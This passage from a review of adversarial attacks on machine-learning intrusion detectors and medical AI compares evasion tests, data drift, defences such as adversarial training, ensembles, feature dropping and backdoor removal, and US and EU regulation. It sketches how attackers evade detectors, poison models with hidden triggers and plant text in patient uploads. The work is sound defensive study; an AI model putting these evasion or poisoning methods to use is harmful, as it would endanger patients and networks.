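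Raj and colleagues also report a score called CLEVER, which is meant to estimate the smallest change that fools a model. They calculate it as the average distance between flows with the same label, which doesn't test the models and gives every model the same score.

Zaro's random forest, by contrast, was about as robust as XGBoost and more robust than both of his neural networks. He had removed the IDs and timestamps, allowed changes to only 42 of 82 features and altered only attacks. An exact search confirmed that at least 99.8% of the attacks tested couldn't evade the random forest when changes were limited to 0.2 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The datasets and scales also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. A company that relied on only one of the papers could choose the kind of detector that the other found least robust.

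Most of Zaro's altered flows were also internally inconsistent. When he repeated the experiment and recalculated rates and totals after each change, the results hardly changed. That makes the scores more credible, but they don't show harm, because nobody sent the altered traffic.

### Tests that make a detector look safer

A weak attack can make a vulnerable detector look robust. With a larger limit of 0.5, Zaro's convolutional network detected 75.8% of attacks altered using a surrogate. It detected 22.0% when the attacker could use its gradients and 18.7% when the attacker could query its scores. A vendor that tested only the surrogate attack could truthfully report 75.8%, but that figure would be relevant only to an attacker without access to the detector, not to one who had bought the same product.

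An attack's success rate overstates its effect if it includes errors that random changes would also have caused. Nassiri and colleagues compared computed changes with random noise of the same size. At the largest change they allowed on CICIDS2017, the computed changes fooled TabICL only 0.6 percentage points more often than the noise did. A high success rate there showed that the model was generally fragile, so faulty measurements might fool it too.

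In some datasets, a single feature is also enough to separate attacks from benign traffic with high accuracy. Nassiri and colleagues found seven such features in CICIDS2017, each more than 97% accurate. All seven describe packet lengths, and four cover only the victim's replies. In N-BaIoT, one timing feature reached 98.9%. A difference this clear may come from the few tools and servers in the recording, in which case it would disappear on another network.

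**Drift.** Researchers often mix old and new flows at random before splitting them into training and test sets, which hides the effect of time. When Zaro trained on the earlier flows and tested on the later ones, the convolutional network's detection of known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%. Its lowest detection rate on altered attacks fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.6%. The flows cover only five days, so this test doesn't measure drift over several months.

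*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses several months of traffic from a large company, recorded in early 2026. A detector trained on the earlier traffic caught 95% of attacks from that period and 89% of later ones. On the CICIDS2017 benchmark, the same design fell from nearly 100% to between 29% and 40%. The benchmark exaggerated the drop because the researchers split its flows by how much they differed, or by type of attack, rather than by date. In the second month of the company's traffic, only about 3% of sampled flows had shifted noticeably.

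The company's data are more realistic, but its existing security system assigned the labels, which experts then checked. Attacks that the system missed may therefore be labelled benign. Updating the detector raised detection of later attacks to 98%, but the new version flagged about 20% of the benign flows from the earlier period. If similar traffic returned, a day of 10 million flows would produce about two million false alerts.

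### From a misread image to a harmed patient

A test on altered medical images measures only one of the things that determine how many patients come to harm. A rough estimate is

$$\text{patients harmed} = N \times r \times s \times (1-c) \times h .$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $r$ the share whose images the attacker can reach, $s$ the attack's success rate, $c$ the chance that someone catches the error, and $h$ the chance that an uncaught error injures the patient. Robust accuracy helps estimate only $s$.

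Suppose an attacker alters 50 scans at each of two hospitals. At the first, every attack fools the model, but radiologists catch 90% of the errors, which leaves five. At the second, only 40% of the attacks fool the model, but nobody checks its output, which leaves 20. The second hospital has the more robust model but four times as many uncaught errors. The harm also depends on the kind of error. A false alarm may lead to another scan or unnecessary surgery, while a missed cancer may go untreated for months.

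A model's accuracy can also fall without an attacker, for example when a hospital has a different scanner or older patients. If the share of cancers that a model detects falls from 90% to 80% at a new hospital, it misses ten more in every 100 patients with cancer. An attacker who hides ten chosen cancers also causes ten more misses. The hospital can estimate the drop in accuracy by testing the model on its own past cases. It can't estimate the effect of an attack this way, because the attacker hasn't altered those cases and can choose patients whose scans nobody else is likely to review.

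A model that resists deliberate changes to its input may still fail when the data differ naturally from its training data. Zaro cites a study by Taori and colleagues of hundreds of models for everyday images, in which robustness to artificial changes gave very little robustness to natural differences between datasets. A hospital therefore needs to test separately how a model handles images from a new scanner and how it withstands an attack.

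### What a useful test would report

To help a company or hospital decide whether to use a model, a test would have to report:

- where and when the data came from, who labelled them, how many duplicates the researchers removed, and whether any single feature gives away the answer
- how many false alerts the model would raise each day at the site's own volume of traffic or scans, and how many of them the staff could check
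- results on later data, on data from another network or hospital, and on kinds of attack missing from the training data, with each training run shown separately
- what the attacker knew, what he could change and how many attempts he had, with random changes of the same size for comparison
- whether the altered attack still worked when someone carried it out, such as whether a flood still overwhelmed its server
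- for a network, how many complete intrusions succeeded before anyone stopped them, and how long the staff took to respond
- for a medical model, how many wrong outputs changed a patient's treatment, what kind of errors they were, and who had a chance to catch them

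## Defences and legal requirements

An attack on a model has several steps, and most defences block only one of them. Frequent retraining, for instance, hinders an attacker who has studied the model, but not one who pads packets blindly. In a 2026 review of evasion, elShehaby and Matrawy sort the defences for detectors by whether they act before the model, on the model or on its output. A convincing test of a defence has to include adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past that particular defence. A defence tested only against older attacks may fail against the first person who studies it.

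### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data, so the model learns to recognise an attack despite the changes. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, tested this defence on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network flows. The success rate of a white-box attack fell from 59.7% to 3.9%, and that of an attack that estimates the gradient from queries fell from 19.8% to 0.8%. Generating the altered flows took 40 to 44 minutes per attack. Each model faced the kind of attack it had trained on, which is the easiest case for this defence.

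Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, found that adversarial training gave almost no benefit against a wider range of attacks. They trained a group of six models on examples from projected gradient descent, the multi-step attack, and tested them on seven kinds of altered flow from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Accuracy averaged 80.3%, compared with 80.9% without it. Against random noise, accuracy was little better than 50% with or without adversarial training. The defence therefore suits an operator who can predict how attackers will change their traffic.

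### Two ensembles from 2026

An ensemble combines several models, so an attacker's change has to fool most of them. Olukola and Rahimi's defence, AMDS, also gives each flow a suspicion score, which rises when the six models are uncertain or disagree, or when the flow is far from normal traffic. The system uses these signs to guess the type of attack, then gives more weight to the models that handle that type best.

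AMDS raised average accuracy from 80.9% to 84.8%. The whole gain came from two of the seven tests, in which the researchers added random noise or a fixed shift to every feature. Against each of the other five attacks, AMDS did slightly worse than the same models using a simple vote. On UNSW-NB15 it made no real difference. AMDS also lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic from 98.3% to 96.3%, which would mean 200,000 more errors a day on a network with ten million daily flows.

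Olukola and Rahimi also tested AMDS against two adaptive attacks, which used full knowledge of the system and were designed to cause an error while keeping the suspicion score low. The better one succeeded 4.2% of the time. However, neither attack lowered the suspicion score, and the simple vote withstood both slightly better than AMDS did, so the attacks may have been weak. AMDS also skips the suspicion score for any flow on which the models confidently agree, so an attacker could aim for that agreement instead. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that two adaptive attacks don't prove the system robust.

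*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) combines seven classifiers with an auto-encoder trained on benign traffic. If the classifiers label a flow benign, the auto-encoder reconstructs it, and the system raises an alert if the reconstruction is poor. On NSL-KDD, the seven classifiers alone detected 72.4% of attacks. Adding the auto-encoder raised this to 77.8%, and adding adversarial training as well raised it to 93.0%.

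This time the attacker did not adapt the attack to the auto-encoder. One set of altered flows came from a generator trained to fool a different group of classifiers, and the other from the fast gradient sign method applied to a separate neural network. An attacker who knew about the auto-encoder could look for changes that it reproduces well, much as Han and colleagues did against Kitsune, which is built from similar networks.

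Soltani and colleagues set the second check's threshold so that 5% of the flows in their validation data exceeded it. If 5% of benign traffic in use also exceeded it, ten million benign flows a day would produce about 500,000 false alerts. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, a nearest-neighbour classifier without any of these defences had a higher F1 score than the full system, whether or not the flows had been altered.

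### Dropping the features an attacker controls

The Perturb-ability Score, from elShehaby and Matrawy's 2024 paper, rates how easily an attacker can change a feature by changing real traffic. An operator can then build a detector from the features that are hard to change. The score is the geometric mean of five parts:

$$PS = \sqrt[5]{s_1 s_2 s_3 s_4 s_5}.$$

The first part, $s_1$, is 0 for protocols, addresses and ports, because changing them would break the connection or the attack. The second ranges from 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature to 1 for a feature with more than 255 possible values. The third is $0.5 + 0.5/2^{c}$, where $c$ is the number of other features strongly correlated with this one. It falls as $c$ rises because changing one feature disturbs the others. The fourth is 0 for features of the victim's replies that the attacker can't influence, and the fifth is 0.5 for averages and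 other features that depend on the whole flow. In these examples, $c = 3$ for every feature.

| Feature | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between the attacker's packets | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Average size of the attacker's packets | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Average size of the victim's replies, beyond the attacker's influence | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
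| Destination port | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

elShehaby and Matrawy count a score of 0.87 or more as high. The average packet size falls just short, although an attacker can change it by padding every packet. The safest version of the defence therefore keeps only features that score 0. That left about half the features in each of two datasets, and the F1 scores of four kinds of model fell by at most 0.003.

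The researchers then repeated the blind padding attack by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi. Before the change, it got up to 39% of attacks past one model, and afterwards it got none past any of them. This result was almost guaranteed, because padding alters only features that the changed models don't use. A better test would be an attack that alters the features they still use. In the accuracy tests, these included the region of the destination address, which a botnet operator can change by renting a server in another country and having the infected machines contact that one instead.

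Detection might also work less well on a company's network. Nassiri and colleagues found that in CICIDS2017 the victim's replies alone are almost enough to identify attacks, so a detector that relies on them could do well on that dataset and badly elsewhere.

An operator who can't retrain the model can instead replace the risky features with fixed typical values while the model is running. In one model, this lowered the F1 score from 0.99 to 0.44 because the model missed about 69% of attacks. Adjusting its thresholds raised the F1 score for malicious traffic to 0.82.

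### Finding and removing a backdoor

These defences act on altered inputs. Spelter and colleagues instead try to find a backdoor after training, before anyone uses it. They search each feature for the smallest change that makes most attacks look benign. A clean model can be sensitive to many features too, so they train a second model of the same design to copy the first one's normal behaviour, using a small set of trusted data, and repeat the search on it. A feature is suspicious if the two models respond to it very differently.

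The ranking combines two differences, one in the size of the change needed and one in how often it works, each divided by the largest value for any feature. When the researchers had poisoned flow duration, these came to 1 and 0.88. The final score is the average of the two and their combined length:

$$\frac{1 + 0.88 + \sqrt{1^2 + 0.88^2}}{3} \approx 1.07 .$$

The next feature scored 0.67, so the method clearly picked out the poisoned one. In another test, the poisoned feature came a close second to a related feature.

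To remove the backdoor, the operator can delete the suspicious rows and retrain. An operator who no longer has the training data can use fine-pruning, which switches off the parts of the network that respond most to the trigger and then briefly trains the rest on clean data. For password guessing with 0.002% of the data poisoned, fine-pruning cut the backdoor's success rate from 79% to 1%. With 0.005% poisoned, the rate fell only from 100% to 26%, though at higher levels of poisoning it fell to 1%. Spelter and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee complete removal.

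They tested the defence on one dataset and one kind of model, against an attacker who made no attempt to hide from the search. An attacker could spread a trigger over many features, as Severi and colleagues did with eight, so that changing any one of them has little effect. The defence also depends on the trusted data being free of poisoned rows. If 500 of ten million rows are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none, but the operator can't tell whether the sample is clean.

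### Protecting medical data on its way to the model

A hospital can often protect the data without changing the model, for example by signing images or authenticating device links. The imaging and glucose experiments described earlier didn't test either defence, so the argument for them is based on how they work.

To sign an image, the scanner uses a secret key to compute a code from the file. The archive, the model's server and the radiologist's computer can check the code, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one pixel. This would reveal changes made between the scanner and the archive, where Mirsky and colleagues attached their small computer. The signature has to cover the patient's identity and the date as well, or someone could substitute another patient's signed scan. Signing doesn't help if a technician alters the image before the scanner signs it, or if malware changes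 what the radiologist's screen shows after the check. The hospital also has to replace or upgrade old scanners, protect the keys, and re-sign images that it compresses for storage.

A glucose sensor can protect its readings in the same way, with a counter added so that an attacker can't replay old ones. If the phone only passes the protected readings on, malware on the phone can block but not alter them. Every maker of a compatible sensor would have to support the scheme. Mitra and colleagues describe a US framework for insulin pumps, glucose monitors and dosing programs that can communicate securely across brands, and five of the seven automated insulin systems they list include such components. Plausibility checks, such as the limit on how fast glucose may change, add some protection against faulty sensors and tampering, but an attacker can get past them by making small changes.

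In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris propose signing each training example together with its label. If someone edits either one, the signature fails, and the developer can return to an earlier clean version. Signing would have exposed most of the attacks that edit a stored dataset. It can't stop an attacker who supplies false data before signing, for example by paying a patient to describe invented symptoms. Developers of text models can also check the models' answers against a medical knowledge graph.

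Comparing the output with that of a second model helps if an attack fools only one of them. Attacks transfer more easily between models that share pretraining, so two products built on the same public network are a poor pair. The comparison also creates work. If each model is wrong on 5% of ordinary scans, independently of the other, they disagree on

$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$$

of them, and a radiologist has to look at 95 scans in every 1,000. A second copy of the same model is a poor checker, as Clusmann and colleagues' tests with planted text showed.

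Clinician review is the last chance to stop a wrong output from harming a patient. It works well against an imperceptible perturbation, because the clinician can still see the original evidence in the image. It works badly against a forged scan, even when radiologists expect forgeries. If a hospital reviews only the scans that the model flags, nobody sees the ones in which an attacker has hidden a tumour.

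Checking some outputs at random avoids that gap. If experts check 300 and find no attack, the hospital can be about 95% confident that attacks affect less than 1% of cases, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would have to check about 30,000.

### Whether to secure the system first

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should secure the system around a model before they harden the model. Hardening can multiply the computation needed for training by 100 to 1,000, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. An intruder who already controls a hospital's records can do harm more easily by editing a diagnosis than by computing a change to a scan that fools the model. The equipment around medical models has many weaknesses. Mitra and colleagues cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical devices,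 including 160 vulnerabilities with a published method of attack.

Raff and colleagues support the argument with a simple model of costs. Suppose a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, the ordinary model has accuracy $A$, and the hardened one is less accurate by $z$. To favour hardening, they assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the hardened one makes only its usual errors on attacks. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the two models are equally good when

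$$k\,p\,(A - z) = (1-p)\,z .$$

The left side is the harm that hardening prevents, and the right side is the harm from the extra errors it causes. In the paper's example, 1% of inputs are attacks, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Hardening is then worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

The answer depends heavily on $k$. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the hardened model in the same example could lose almost 48 points and still be the better choice. For a network where one flow in 100,000 is malicious, a defence that lowers accuracy by two points, as AMDS did, is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs roughly 2,000 times as much as a false alarm. A serious break-in could easily cost 2,000 times as much as the minute an analyst spends on a false alarm. But the formula assumes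 that staff can deal with all the false alarms, which would be impossible with 200,000 more a day.

Securing the system also does not prevent attacks through legitimate channels. Anyone can send traffic to a company's public server, a patient can upload a letter with hidden text, and a dermatologist can photograph a mole from whichever angle suits him. A signature would confirm only that the photograph came from his camera. Raff and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they rate evasion through ordinary access as realistic. They also consider hardening one of the few workable answers to the Cylance bypass, because the attackers had the product on their own computers. They rate poisoning as unrealistic for an average company, but this is harder to accept when a detector learns from its own network's traffic.

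The recommended order makes sense for stored scans and patient records, where an attacker first has to break in. Where outsiders supply the input, an organisation also has to limit the effect of a false input. It can drop the features that outsiders control, harden the model, or require a person to approve important actions.

### What regulators require

Since March 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to address cybersecurity in new applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that it has processes to keep the device and related systems secure, and list the software components. The statute doesn't prescribe particular tests. The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices recommends testing whether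 the security controls work, how the software handles malformed inputs, and whether specialists can break in. A device could pass all of these tests and still accept a false glucose reading that is correctly formatted.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance specifically on AI-enabled devices. It recommends testing performance on data kept separate from the training data and reporting results for different groups of patients. According to Mitra and colleagues, it also lists poisoning and evasion among the threats to consider. Such guidance isn't binding, and it was still a draft when Mitra and colleagues described it in 2025, so a manufacturer should check for a final version before relying on its wording.

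Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries of AI-enabled devices that manufacturers had submitted to the FDA. For over 65% of the devices, the summary described no method of security assessment or one the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned such an assessment until 2014, but more recent ones do so increasingly often. Some manufacturers may have done assessments that appear only in their full applications, which aren't public, and many of the devices are older than the 2023 requirement. The researchers also judged adequacy by whether a method covers connected equipment, which their own tools are designed to cover. Under that standard, a company whose model uses other firms' cameras, for example, would check each compatible camera for known flaws and either protect against them or warn customers not to connect that camera.

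In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It calls for measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate". Under Article 9, the provider must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the Act does not specify which attacks to test or what result counts as a pass. Article 15 also uses the phrase "unauthorised third parties", which fits an intruder better than a doctor who chooses a favourable photograph.

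These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. A company's intrusion detector will usually fall outside Article 15, because the Act's introductory text says that components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

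Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary and requires no tests. However, a manufacturer can use the taxonomy's terms to state exactly which attacks a product has faced.
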